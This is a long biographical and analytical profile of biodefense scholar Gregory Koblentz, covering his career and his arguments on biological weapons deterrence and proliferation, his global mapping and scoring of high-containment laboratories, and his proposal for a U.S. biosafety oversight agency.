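# Gregory Koblentz: biodefense scholar and biosecurity policy analyst

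## Who is Gregory Koblentz, and what posts has he held?

Gregory D. Koblentz is a political scientist at George Mason University in Virginia who studies biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. In the university's *Gregory Koblentz, PhD*, he describes his research as covering the causes and consequences of the spread of these weapons to states and other groups, and ways to reduce the risk. He directs the Biodefense Graduate Program at the university's Schar School of Policy and Government. He and the biosecurity researcher Filippa Lentzos run the Global BioLabs Initiative, which tracks high-containment laboratories around the world.

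Biodefense covers measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks with biological agents. Biosafety covers measures to prevent accidental exposure to dangerous organisms or their release. Biosecurity covers measures to prevent the theft or deliberate misuse of such organisms, and of the knowledge and tools for working with them. Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results someone could also use to cause harm. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the 1972 treaty that bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons.

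Reporters and officials have consulted Koblentz since at least 2014, when he told Reuters for a story about federal laboratories that "organizations are notoriously bad at policing themselves." The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation keeps a list of such quotations. In 2016, he briefed the United Nations Security Council on how emerging technologies might help non-state groups armed with weapons of mass destruction, according to his author profile at The Conversation. In June 2024, he testified at a Senate hearing on the origins of COVID-19, where he argued for a new federal agency to oversee biological risks, according to George Mason University's *Preventing a Pandemic* (2024). He has also testified on state toxin-weapon programs before the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which published a report on toxins in May 2026, according to his program's newsletter, the Pandora Report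 (2026).

Part of the explanation is probably that the field is small. George Mason University advertises its biodefense degree as one of few in the country, though that is a recruiting pitch. Koblentz's range probably matters too. He can draw on his own published work to discuss a nerve agent attack, a laboratory accident and a nuclear standoff, which few specialists in any one of these can do.

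### Education and early posts

Koblentz worked on nuclear weapons before he turned to biological ones. The fullest record of his career is the CV attached to George Mason University's *Gregory Koblentz*, which has entries up to October 2023. His earlier CV, from about 2021, agrees with it on his degrees and jobs. It also lists an article about Russia's agreement to follow international limits on missile exports, which he and Jon Wolfsthal wrote for *Arms Control Today* in September 1993, three years before Koblentz finished college.

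He earned a bachelor's degree with honors from Brown University in 1996, then joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, as a junior fellow in its nuclear non-proliferation project. He wrote and edited chapters of *Tracking Nuclear Proliferation 1998*, a reference guide in maps and charts, and helped organize a conference for 300 people during his time there in 1996 and 1997. In the summer of 1998 he interned at the State Department in the office of the under secretary for arms control, where he helped prepare a briefing for the Secretary of State on non-proliferation policy. He received a master's in public policy from Harvard's Kennedy School in 1999.

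He turned next to terrorism and public health, working from 1999 to 2000 as a research specialist for Harvard's Executive Session on Domestic Preparedness. This was a task force of federal, state and local practitioners working out how American cities and states should prepare for terrorist attacks. He wrote two discussion papers for it, both dated 2001. One surveyed biological terrorism and the country's preparedness program, and the other described the federal programs that helped states and cities prepare for attacks with weapons of mass destruction.

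The anthrax letters that year sickened 22 people and killed five. As the Pandora Report noted in September 2026, the letters and the September 11 attacks sped up the growth of the modern American biodefense system, including federal regulation of work with the most dangerous agents. When biodefense became a national priority, Koblentz was already working in the field as a research assistant in the Security Studies Program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

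He spent 2002–2003 at Harvard's Olin Institute for Strategic Studies as a pre-doctoral fellow in national security and received his PhD in political science from MIT in 2004. He then spent a postdoctoral year at MIT and held visiting posts at Georgetown University in 2005 and 2006, where he taught international relations theory, military security, and terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. From 2003 to 2011, he also taught a summer course at MIT on pandemics and bioterrorism for professionals.

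Koblentz's training is in how states and organizations behave. None of his degrees is in a natural science, but many of his technical publications have scientists as co-authors, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt and the chemist Stefano Costanzi.

### George Mason University

Koblentz joined George Mason in 2007 as an assistant professor of government and politics and deputy director of the biodefense program. He became an associate professor in 2012 and director of the program in 2015. He seems to have taken over as director around the middle of that year. In *BioPrepWatch* (2015), a notice from late July, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation introduced him as "now the Director" above a press quotation that still listed him as deputy director.

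He still holds both posts. His author's note in *War on the Rocks*, a national security magazine, listed him as an associate professor in March 2026, and the Pandora Report (2026) again identified him as the program's director in November 2026. According to his CV, his duties as director include developing the curriculum, recruiting faculty, managing admissions, running the doctoral qualifying exams and supervising doctoral students.

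He continued his nuclear work after the move. In 2012–2013 he held a Stanton Nuclear Security Fellowship at the Council on Foreign Relations to research a book on why states share nuclear weapons technology. The Council published his report *Strategic Stability in the Second Nuclear Age* in 2014. *Meet Your 2014 Summer Program Faculty* (2014), in the program's newsletter, Pandora Report, described him as still working on a book about nuclear proliferation. His CV listed no such book as of late 2023.

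Much of Koblentz's recent writing is about chemical weapons. *Why Did the United States Lift Sanctions on Assad's Chemical Weapons Scientists?* (2026), which he wrote with Rebecca Earnhardt and Joel Keep, examines the Trump administration's decision in June 2025 to take 266 employees of Syria's main chemical weapons center off the Treasury's sanctions list. The biodefense program's database of everyone the United States sanctioned over Syrian chemical weapons between 2011 and 2025 contains 306 people, so the decision left only 40 under sanctions. Neither the State Department nor the Treasury would explain it on the record. Koblentz and his co-authors pointed to a rushed overhaul that caught sanctions officials by surprise. They argued that the fall of the Assad government had not made the sanctions redundant, since Washington was still pressing Syria's new government to account for the old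 program, and they called for the administration to put the names back.

In the autumn of 2026 he published two more articles on the same theme, which the Pandora Report summarized. In one, he criticized the United States for withholding its $17 million annual dues from the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty against those weapons. In the other, he reviewed Syria's progress since Assad's fall and found that support for the victims of chemical attacks had received the least attention. He spoke on these subjects that November in Brussels, at the European Union's conference on non-proliferation and disarmament.

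### The program and its newsletter

The Biodefense Graduate Program teaches students to assess natural and man-made biological threats and to develop policy responses to them. Its stated goal has hardly changed since the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Biodefense Graduate Program* (2010) described it as bridging the gap between scientists and policymakers and welcomed applicants from both the natural and the social sciences. The master's degree, according to George Mason University's *Biodefense, MS*, combines a foundation in microbiology and biotechnology with the study of security and organizations. In 2014 the program's staff told prospective students they could read Koblentz's *Living Weapons* (2009) as a "one book version" of the degree.

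Students can earn a PhD, a master's degree in person or online, or a graduate certificate. The certificate requires 15 credits and covers threat assessment, non-proliferation, and medical and public health preparedness, according to George Mason University's *Biodefense (Graduate Certificate)*. Master's students finish with a capstone course in global health security. In spring 2027, science policy consultant Sarah Carter will teach a new course on AI and biosecurity. Since 2012, Koblentz has also directed a short summer course on pandemics, bioterrorism and global health security for working professionals.

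The program is more than 20 years old and, according to the Pandora Report in April 2026, has over 400 alumni. Many work for the government. George Mason University lists recent employers including the CIA, the FBI, the Departments of Defense, State, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, and Energy, and defense contractors. Deborah Harden, an engineer and Air Force veteran, enrolled because she had to raise money for biological research at Battelle, a nonprofit that helps run national laboratories. Koblentz advised her 2014 master's project on what happens to American-funded biosecurity programs abroad after the funding stops. Brian Mazanec, who wrote an article with Koblentz comparing cyber and biological weapons, received his PhD in 2014. He became an acting head of infrastructure security at the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in November 2026. Kimberly Ma, a current doctoral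 student, is the ninth student or graduate of the program to win a place in the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship at Johns Hopkins University, according to George Mason University (2026).

*U.S. News & World Report* ranked the Schar School fourth in the nation for homeland security and emergency management in 2026. The newsletter credits the biodefense program with much of that result, but the ranking covers the whole field, so it is only indirect evidence about the biodefense degree.

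The program's students and faculty write the *Pandora Report*, a free weekly email newsletter on biodefense and global health security. Koblentz is listed as editor-in-chief on his university profile, and Carmen Shaw was managing editor in September 2026. A typical issue starts with a few short articles, followed by reading lists, events, fellowships and calls for experts. The November 6, 2026 issue covered bird flu in dairy herds, a new federal policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and a crisis exercise designed by a doctoral student. The newsletter's website also has longer commentaries, policy briefs and a collection of biosecurity studies by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific.

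Students can publish in it, and outsiders can use it as a convenient digest of a scattered field. The program also uses it to advertise its degrees and report its director's articles and talks, so any praise it gives them is weak evidence of their quality.

### Advisory roles and outside ties

Koblentz's longest outside affiliation is with the Scientists Working Group on Chemical and Biological Security, which he joined in 2005. The group dates from 1989 and has worked under the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy organization, since 2003. Its members are volunteers with technical or policy experience who write reports. According to the center, they also hold seminars and briefings for American and foreign officials and monitor the U.S. government's biodefense activities.

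In a statement published by Common Dreams (2010), the group argued that a national commission on weapons of mass destruction had overstated the danger of bioterrorism, and that money should go to public health capacities useful against any infectious disease. Koblentz was a member at the time, though he may not have agreed with the whole statement.

Koblentz also sits on the security working group of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American nonprofit that brings together university and industry researchers who design biological systems. He previously served on a World Health Organization working group that helped prepare global guidance on the responsible use of the life sciences.

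According to EBRC's *Gregory Koblentz*, he has given unpaid advice to DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, and to the Open Society Justice Initiative, a human rights law organization. At DARPA he joined the panel on ethical, legal and social questions for PREPARE, a program to protect people from biological and other threats by temporarily adjusting the activity of their genes.

Koblentz has also been a consultant to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, on a project that applies computing to the control of chemical weapons. He joined the biological threat advisory board of Heat Biologics, a North Carolina biotechnology company listed on his later CV as Nighthawk Biosciences. Neither CV lists any fees. The Heat Biologics seat is the most relevant to his policy advice, since a firm with a biothreat board may gain from government spending on biodefense. From 2009 to 2015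 he was also a consultant to Computer Sciences Corporation, an information technology contractor.

| Body | Role | Dates | Latest listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists Working Group | Member | 2005 to present | March 2026 |
| EBRC security working group | Member | From 2022 | Late 2023 |
| World Health Organization working group | Member | 2021–2022 | Ended |
| DARPA ethics panel (PREPARE) | Member, unpaid | From 2019 | Late 2023 |
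| Open Society Justice Initiative | Adviser, unpaid | From 2019 | Late 2023 |
| Stimson Center | Consultant | From 2020 | Late 2023 |
| Heat Biologics, later Nighthawk Biosciences | Advisory board member | From 2021 | Late 2023 |

Only the first of these is certainly current, because the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation described Koblentz as a member of the Working Group in March 2026. He listed the entries marked late 2023 as ongoing on his George Mason University CV, but some may have ended since.

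His research grants have come from a similar mix of public and private sources. The Smith Richardson Foundation funded a 2017–2018 study of genome editing and biosecurity on which he was a co-investigator. A Defense Department program funded his 2019–2020 work on lessons from Pakistan for preventing nuclear sharing by Iran and North Korea, and a foundation called Building a Stronger Future supported a 2022–2023 project on the global governance of biological risks.

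## What did his doctoral work and first book argue about biological weapons?

In his early work, Koblentz tried to explain how biological weapons affect relations between states. Previous studies were mostly about how many people the weapons could kill, and he thought they had missed less obvious dangers, many of which come from secrecy. He completed his dissertation, *Pathogens as weapons*, at MIT in 2004 under Stephen Van Evera, a scholar of the causes of war. It covers proliferation, deterrence, civil-military relations and threat assessment. A shorter version with the same title came out in the winter 2003–04 issue of the journal *International Security*.

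In that article, *Pathogens as Weapons* (2004), he started from the premise that biological warfare favors the attacker. In 1991, American intelligence estimated the cost of Iraq's biological weapons program at $100–200 million. The Pentagon later spent more than $250 million over six years vaccinating troops against anthrax alone, and by January 2003 only 83,000 of 2.4 million service members had completed the course. Koblentz called such comparisons "somewhat crude," which seems right, since protecting a very large military is bound to be expensive.

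The attacker's advantage also depends on surprise. A defender with good intelligence can prepare hospitals, drugs and vaccines, so states with biological weapons have a strong reason to hide them.

### Proliferation

Koblentz argued that it is extremely difficult to keep biological weapons from those who want them, who are mostly states and terrorists hoping to overturn the existing order.

Verification is difficult because a weapons program needs much the same equipment, skills and materials as a vaccine plant or a defensive laboratory, so inspectors can find little that proves hostile intent. The Biological Weapons Convention has no provisions for verification. Negotiations to strengthen it collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft protocol as too weak to catch a hidden program and so intrusive that it would put commercial and military secrets at risk. Koblentz pointed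 out that the safeguards compliant states demand for their secrets also make it easier for other states to cheat.

Supporters of the treaty, including the arms control scholar Marie Chevrier, had argued that even a small chance of detection would deter cheating, because the weapons had little military use. Koblentz disputed that they had little military use. He traced this assumption to 1969, when the United States gave up its program, and noted that a country with enormous nuclear and conventional forces could do without biological weapons. The Soviet Union expanded its program soon afterward.

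He argues that biological weapons suit aggressors. States content with the status quo would risk losing allies by using them, surprise helps attackers more than defenders, and disease leaves cities and factories intact for a conqueror.

Koblentz supports this claim better with reasoning than with evidence. He acknowledged that secrecy makes motives hard to study, and he inferred them largely from the properties of the weapons. He pointed to a rise in the number of states suspected of developing biological weapons, from four in 1972 to thirteen, but elsewhere in the same article he argued that governments often get such suspicions wrong. He also cited a 2002 State Department list of treaty violators that included Iraq.

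His George Mason colleague Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley later challenged the idea that biological weapons are easy to acquire. In a 2013 article, whose abstract appeared in Pandora Report's *Koblentz on Viral Warfare, Cyber Security, Chem/Bio, and Nuclear Weapons Accidents*, she criticized the belief that people can readily learn the necessary skills from scientific documents and stressed tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. Koblentz had called the technical obstacles real but surmountable for those with the right skills, materials and equipment. He had also noted that no terrorist group had yet built a biological weapon able to cause mass casualties, which fits her account.

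### Deterrence

The political scientist Susan Martin argued in 2002 that biological weapons would let even small states deter threats to their vital interests and keep major powers from intervening. She expected them to change world politics even more than nuclear weapons, because more states could obtain them. Koblentz agreed that a biological attack could, under the right conditions, kill as many people as a nuclear one, but he denied that biological weapons would deter in the same way.

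Strategic deterrence requires a state to be able to absorb a surprise attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. The attacker also has to know this beforehand. Koblentz compared the two kinds of arsenal against that standard:

- **Certainty of effect.** Scientists understand nuclear explosions well and have tested them extensively. Disease acts after a delay and varies with the conditions, and no state can realistically test a biological weapon's effects without mass experiments on people. An aggressor can at least choose its moment, but a state that is retaliating may not be able to.
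- **Defenses.** Nothing protects a city effectively from a nuclear strike, while vaccines, drugs and air filters can reduce the harm from a biological one. These defenses need not be complete to weaken deterrence. They only have to make the retaliating state doubt that it could do enough damage.
- **Secrecy.** Since defenses exist, a biological arsenal works best when the enemy knows little about it. A deterrent threat has to be public, though, and the details that would make it credible would also help the enemy prepare.
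- **Attribution.** By the 1970s, the superpowers could detect and track the aircraft and missiles that carried nuclear weapons. A covert biological attack may leave no sign of who was responsible.

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq kept a hidden reserve of missiles with chemical and biological warheads. Their commanders had authority to launch if a nuclear weapon struck Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership there. Israel and the United States learned of this policy only in 1995, from Iraqi officials, so its secrecy prevented it from deterring either of them during the war. Koblentz allowed that biological weapons might still deter an enemy from using the same kind of weapon, or add to a state's general ability to deter.

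The attribution problem also makes it harder to deter others from attacking. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released biological agents about a dozen times in the early 1990s, and nobody noticed until its leaders went on trial years later. The attacks had failed because the cult unknowingly used harmless versions of the agents. An attacker who expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation, and might start a war between two other countries by framing one of them.

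Koblentz worried that governments unable to rely on deterrence would strike first. His example was the 1998 American cruise missile attack on a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan. Officials believed the plant was linked to chemical weapons for al-Qaeda and went ahead despite doubts within the administration about the intelligence.

Matthew Sprinkel, a recent graduate who reviewed Koblentz's first book for the national security website Lawfare, objected to the point about defenses. Sprinkel (2015), in *Living Weapons*, asked how defenses could be too inefficient to protect against an attack yet good enough to undermine deterrence, and concluded that it was a matter of degree. Koblentz's reasoning mostly holds, because it is far easier to create doubt than to protect everyone.

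Judging by his own figures, however, the doubt may be small for civilians. Before the 2003 Iraq war, the United States planned to vaccinate 440,000 civilian health workers and officials against smallpox. By late 2003 it had vaccinated fewer than 40,000 of them, although the military had vaccinated more than 500,000 of its people. The arguments based on uncertainty and secrecy therefore seem stronger than the argument based on defenses.

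### Civilian control and threat assessment

Koblentz also argued that secrecy weakens a government's control over its own program. His main example was the Soviet Union. In May 1990, President Mikhail Gorbachev secretly ordered a halt to research, development and testing at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that developed and produced biological weapons. Its head, General Yury Kalinin, inserted a loophole that let funding continue and then withheld the order from the directors of Biopreparat's institutes. The order had little effect except that Biopreparat hid its work better from civilians in the Kremlin.

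Koblentz explained this through principal-agent theory, which deals with people who act on behalf of others and know more than those they answer to. Program managers can use that knowledge to protect their budgets, avoid blame or resist policy changes. He found similar problems in South Africa, where managers misled two presidents about the program, and at the CIA, which kept toxins it should have destroyed after President Nixon ended the American program.

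The pattern appears under such different governments, which is good evidence for it. Sprinkel noted that secrecy has similar effects in many areas of national security, so the claim about biological weapons is partly a matter of degree. Part of Koblentz's evidence for it is that the Soviet biological program was more highly classified than the nuclear one.

Secrecy also leads foreign governments to underestimate or overestimate weapons programs. Before the 1991 war, American intelligence agencies knew enough about Iraq's program for the military to vaccinate some troops, but they missed the main production plant at al-Hakam. Before the 2003 invasion, they wrongly believed that Iraq had stocks of biological agents and an active program larger than the one it had in 1991.

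Koblentz argued that only insiders can reveal what a government intends. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a major Soviet biological weapons institute, defected in 1989, and Britain and the United States then doubled their estimates of the number of Soviet facilities. But informants can also pass on false information, and Koblentz noted that some may have done so before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

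Underestimating a program leaves a country unprepared, while overestimating one can lead it to expand its defensive research, which other states may mistake for weapons work and answer with programs of their own. Koblentz's cases show that both errors happen and can be serious, but not how often intelligence agencies assess programs correctly, since successes attract less attention.

### *Living Weapons*

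Koblentz's *Living Weapons* (2009) developed the same arguments with longer case studies. In a Rorotoko essay about the book, also titled *Living Weapons* (2009), he presented them as paradoxes. States and terrorists have rarely used biological weapons, even though many people fear them. More states sought the weapons after governments banned them by treaty in 1972. People call them "the poor man's atomic bomb," but they cannot deter as nuclear weapons do.

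His account of deterrence explains the last of these. The spread after 1972 follows from his account of proliferation, because the treaty mainly bound states willing to obey it and provided no way to catch the others. In the 2004 article, he suggested that international bans may have helped prompt the Japanese and Soviet programs.

His claim that the weapons are useful is harder to reconcile with how rarely they have been used. In 2004, he attributed the rarity to moral, practical and political restraints, and argued that all of these were weakening. For example, most of the states then under suspicion had joined the BWC, and new biotechnology was making the weapons easier to handle.

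He also changed some of his vocabulary in the book. He preferred "multiuse" to "dual-use" because biotechnology's civilian, defensive and offensive applications overlap, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological Discombobulation* (2009). He objected to "WMD" and "chem-bio" because they hide the differences between kinds of weapon.

The book's main case on verification is the United Nations inspection of Iraq in the 1990s. The inspectors established that Iraq had run an offensive program, but they worked under conditions imposed on one country after a war. Koblentz doubted that inspectors could achieve the same under a treaty with many members.

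In *Living Weapons tackles biowarfare*, a review for the Johns Hopkins student newspaper, Greg Sgammato (2009) complained that Koblentz contradicted himself on terrorism, stressing how urgent the threat was and then arguing that technical hurdles made bioterrorism unlikely. The two positions are compatible if the main danger comes from states, whose programs Koblentz had described in 2004 as more numerous and more advanced than those of terrorists.

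Sprinkel's complaint about the book's six closing recommendations is harder to answer. They include stronger defenses, more openness about defensive research and a revived BWC. Sprinkel found them sensible but so brief that they read almost like an afterthought.

### Rulers who fear their own people

Koblentz returned to the problem of flawed assessments in a 2011 article on the limits of expert risk estimates, "Predicting Peril or the Peril of Prediction?" "Regime Security" (2013) made a larger change to his earlier theory. His dissertation had associated biological weapons with states that wanted to challenge the international order, but he now argued that authoritarian rulers may also want chemical and biological weapons because they fear coups, insurgencies or rivals at home.

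Syria's use of chemical weapons against its own people made the article urgent, but its case studies are South Africa and Iraq, according to the abstract in the Pandora Report. His 2004 article had already mentioned South Africa's use of biological agents in counterinsurgency, although its theory barely covers rulers who are content with their place in the world and afraid of their own people.

Koblentz warned that governments may choose the wrong strategy for deterring such rulers if they overlook this motive. Later research on Syria supports him, though only indirectly, because it concerns chemical rather than biological weapons. In *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons*, Matthew Moran, Wyn Bowen and Jeffrey Knopf found that threats of retaliation and occasional air strikes were not enough, according to a review summarized in the Pandora Report (2026). They recommended understanding what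 the other side wants and offering it credible assurances if it cooperates.

### The deterrence question in 2026

The policy debate has since turned toward deterrence by denial, which means persuading an attacker that a biological attack would fail. Parthemore and Weber (2021) proposed this approach during the COVID-19 pandemic in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*. *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, has a similar idea in its title.

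*A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026), by the National Defense University's Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction, brought the subject to senior American officials. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency sponsored the work. Koblentz appeared at the launch on March 12, 2026, probably as a panelist. Tune (2026), in *DTRA, NDU Host High-Stakes Rollout of New Biological Weapons Deterrence Framework*, included a photograph of him with the panel's moderator and a Pentagon official, but did not quote him. The university's notice, INSS's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence Rollout Event* (2026), credits the report to the center, and there is no public sign that Koblentz helped write it.

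Much of the framework fits his earlier views. Its three parts are preparing for attacks and limiting their effects, keeping pathogens and expertise from adversaries, and identifying and punishing attackers. In 2004, Koblentz argued that better vaccines, detection and treatment could deter attacks by making their success uncertain. His book also recommended cooperative non-proliferation programs and better forensics. He wanted stronger defenses to come with openness, so that other states would not mistake them for weapons work, but Tune's outline of the framework includes no such measure.

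In a 2013 article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley challenged both Koblentz and the framework. She argued that the growth of biodefense after 2001 had been counterproductive because it was based on an account that emphasized the benefits of biological weapons and played down the difficulty of making and using them. If she is right, a government's efforts to show that the weapons would fail can make them more attractive.

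The threat of punishment fits Koblentz's earlier work least well. At the launch, Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon official in charge of nuclear deterrence and chemical and biological defense policy, said that those who use biological weapons "will regret their choice." That threat can deter only attackers who expect to be caught and care about the consequences. When Koblentz wrote in 2004, the FBI had not identified the sender of the anthrax letters, and he described forensic capabilities as limited. Tune (2026) reports in *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout* that the framework relies partly on AI to improve forensics. Even reliable attribution would do little to deter the apocalyptic groups Koblentz described in 2004, some of which might welcome retaliation.

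## What has he found and proposed on the oversight of dangerous research?

After early work on governments that hid weapons programs behind legitimate biology, Koblentz turned to the harm that legitimate biology itself can do through an accident, a theft or the publication of a dangerous result. In a 2014 article, he called dual-use research a "wicked problem," a planning term for a problem that nobody can define neatly or solve permanently.

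His main partner in this work is Filippa Lentzos, who directs a graduate program in science and international security at King's College London. They have written together since 2016 and launched the Global BioLabs Initiative in May 2021, when people were arguing over whether COVID-19 had come from a laboratory in Wuhan. George Mason University's *A New Interactive Map Reveals Where the Deadliest Germs Are Studied* (2021) presented their map as a guide to the many similar laboratories elsewhere.

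### Counting the laboratories

The map began with BSL-4 laboratories, which have the highest level of containment and handle lethal, contagious pathogens with few or no effective treatments, such as the Ebola virus. Countries define maximum containment differently, so the team used the World Health Organization's criteria. They took laboratories' names from earlier studies, read the institutions' websites, searched the literature, contacted the laboratories and asked outside experts to review the results. This method relies on what laboratories disclose, so it would probably miss a site that a government wanted to hide.

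The team found 59 BSL-4 laboratories in 23 countries in 2021, counting those in operation, under construction or planned. The total had reached 67 by September 2022, according to George Mason University's *Continuing to Track the Labs that Handle the Most Dangerous Pathogens* (2022). By early 2023 it was 69, in 27 countries, according to King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023), which Koblentz and Lentzos wrote with five colleagues.

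Of the 69 laboratories, only 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned, some of which may never be built. Nine countries had announced 12 new laboratories since the start of the pandemic, and five of those countries had never had one. About three-quarters of the laboratories with a known location were in cities, which the team defined as having more than 50,000 people within 2.5 miles. Most were government public health laboratories, and fewer than one in five worked mainly for defense.

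The team also found 57 laboratories that described themselves as BSL-3+. When they do unusually risky work, these laboratories take precautions beyond those of BSL-3, the level below BSL-4. They may give staff extra training, for example, or filter the exhaust air. Some have carried out gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or virulent. No international guidance defines BSL-3+, and there is little research on whether the added precautions are adequate. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention must declare BSL-4 laboratories in their annual reports, but they don't have to declare BSL-3+ laboratories.

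The BSL-3+ finding is probably more useful to policymakers than the BSL-4 total. Experts agree on roughly what a BSL-4 laboratory should look like, but a laboratory can call itself BSL-3+ on its own authority, and others may do similar work without using the label.

### Scoring the countries

Koblentz and Lentzos also graded the 27 countries on biorisk management, their term for the combination of biosafety, biosecurity and the oversight of dual-use research. They used 41 metrics, of which 18 concern biosafety, 18 biosecurity and five dual-use research. A country earns points for laws, regulations and other binding rules that the public can read. It earns none for voluntary government guidance, but it can earn a few points for scientists' own codes of conduct and for participation in international groups.

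The United States scored 42 out of 48, second to Canada's 46:

| Part of the scorecard | Points available | U.S. score | What the United States lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety | 20 | 19 | A national biosafety oversight body (1 point) |
| Biosecurity | 18 | 18 | Nothing |
| Dual-use research | 10 | 5 | A national law (4 points) and a national oversight body in place of review by funding agencies (1 point) |
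| Total | 48 | 42 | |

A law that created a national agency for biosafety and dual-use research would earn all six missing points. Koblentz later proposed such an agency, so the scorecard has his preferred policy built into it. A low score is therefore not independent evidence that the policy would work.

Of the 27 countries, 21 scored high on biosafety but only 12 on biosecurity. Canada was the only one to score high on dual-use research, while 24 scored low. Only France and the United States earned the point for requiring checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

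The point given to the United States seems inconsistent with the team's rule against counting voluntary guidance. The federal framework that set screening requirements for recipients of research funding dates from 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The scorecard also counts whistleblower laws three times, once in each part, even if they do not mention laboratories. France's only point for dual-use research came from such a law. These choices could change a country's score by a few points, but they hardly affect the main finding that dual-use oversight is rare.

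A larger problem, which Koblentz and Lentzos acknowledged, is that the scores measure countries' written rules, not whether laboratories follow them. National scores also miss stricter rules adopted by a province or an individual laboratory. To get some idea of whether governments could enforce their rules, the team ranked the same countries on governance and stability, using indexes from the World Bank, Freedom House and others. Twelve of the 51 operating BSL-4 laboratories were in countries in the lower half for governance, as were 10 of the 18 planned or under construction.

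That is a reason for concern about the new laboratories, but it is weak evidence about how safe any one of them will be. The team did not compare its scores with accident rates, which would have been difficult because many countries do not require laboratories to report accidents in a consistent way.

The 2023 edition appears to be the latest. King's College London named no funder in it. Koblentz's 2022–2023 grant from Building a Stronger Future may have paid for part of the project.

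### What he told the House in 2023

Koblentz presented these findings to a House subcommittee in April 2023. His prepared statement, *Biosafety and Risky Research* (Koblentz, 2023), called for changes in laboratories, national governments and international bodies.

Koblentz wanted laboratories to adopt ISO 35001, an international standard for managing biological risks. It requires managers to assess risks, provide resources, train staff and find the causes of accidents to prevent repeats, but it does not prescribe particular equipment. Following the standard also leaves a written record that an outside auditor can check. Koblentz called it "low-hanging fruit" because countries had already negotiated it.

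He said governments should ideally have a national body with authority over both public and private laboratories. He also asked them to set safety standards for scientists who collect samples from wild animals, since few countries had any, and urged them to publish their annual declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention. Of the 20 countries that operated BSL-4 laboratories and submitted declarations, only nine made them public.

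At the international level, he wanted the World Health Organization, which he had advised on guidance for the life sciences, to define BSL-3+ and set up biorisk centers in regions without one. Because large organizations move slowly, he also recommended "minilateralism," in which a small group of willing countries acts first and others join later. For example, a network of regulators from 11 countries could inspect one another's laboratories against ISO 35001, much as nuclear operators review each other's plants.

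Countries with weak rules can stay out of this kind of peer review, so it may help least where it is most needed. Membership in international groups is also a poor guide to what a country does at home. In the 2023 scores, Saudi Arabia earned nine of 14 points for international engagement but three of 48 overall. Taiwan, which many of these groups exclude, earned four for engagement and 35 overall. Koblentz and Lentzos accepted that small groups would give up broad membership to act faster, and presented such groups as an addition to the treaty and the World Health Organization.

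### The case for a national agency

Koblentz had been making a more ambitious argument for the United States, that it should have a single oversight agency. In February 2023 he and Rocco Casagrande, the founder of Gryphon Scientific, published a *New York Times* opinion article, "Biology is dangerously outpacing policy," which Koblentz later cited as one of several early calls for such an agency. Casagrande was also studying how much work private companies do with human pathogens, which matters because many federal policies apply only to government-funded research.

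Koblentz repeated the argument in his Senate testimony in June 2024. That October, he and two specialists in university biosafety, David Gillum and Rebecca Moritz, set out a detailed plan for a National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency.

They argued that the existing system is too fragmented. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture share control of the most dangerous pathogens. The Department of Transportation regulates shipping, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets rules for the research it funds. These agencies sometimes change their rules without consulting one another, and a private laboratory may fall outside most of them. They gave the example of a company in Reedley, California, that stored human pathogens without proper precautions until officials discovered it by chance.

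The new agency would take over many of these programs, along with their staff and budgets. It would also need new powers from Congress, because it would oversee all life sciences research in the country, including private and classified work. Its main powers would be to:

- set binding standards for the design, construction and certification of high-containment laboratories
- keep a national register of BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, inspect them and penalize violations
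- review dual-use research and experiments on potential pandemic pathogens, whoever pays for them
- enforce rules on DNA orders, imports of biological materials and the care of laboratory animals
- collect accident reports, run a whistleblower hotline and investigate what went wrong

A company that wanted to open a BSL-3 laboratory, for instance, would build to the agency's standard, join the register and employ staff with the required training. Inspectors would then visit. If someone became infected, the company would report it, and the agency would investigate and could change the rules for everyone. The agency would also fund experiments to test which precautions work, using less hazardous organisms as stand-ins, and drop precautions that proved useless.

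The agency would not fund high-risk research. Koblentz and his co-authors wanted it to be separate from any research funder, because an organization has a conflict of interest when it both promotes and oversees a field. They took this standard for independence from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

The most practical objection is that more regulation would slow research and cost money. The authors replied that binding rules would apply to the riskiest work, with voluntary guidance for the rest, and that scientists would deal with one office instead of several. A single office would plausibly help universities, which already answer to many regulators, but would do little for private companies that currently answer to few. The authors acknowledged that the agency would need new funding but did not estimate how much.

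A new agency could also duplicate the work of existing ones. Under the plan, the Environmental Protection Agency would keep its role in the release of modified microbes, and workplace safety officials would keep theirs, so some coordination problems would remain. The risk of duplication would be greater if Congress gave the agency new powers without transferring the existing programs to it, because laboratories would then have another regulator.

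Politics is probably the hardest obstacle, as Koblentz and his colleagues acknowledged. Many politicians dislike creating agencies, and some interest groups would rather stay unregulated. But they argued that waiting is also risky, because Congress might rush through a worse law after a serious accident.

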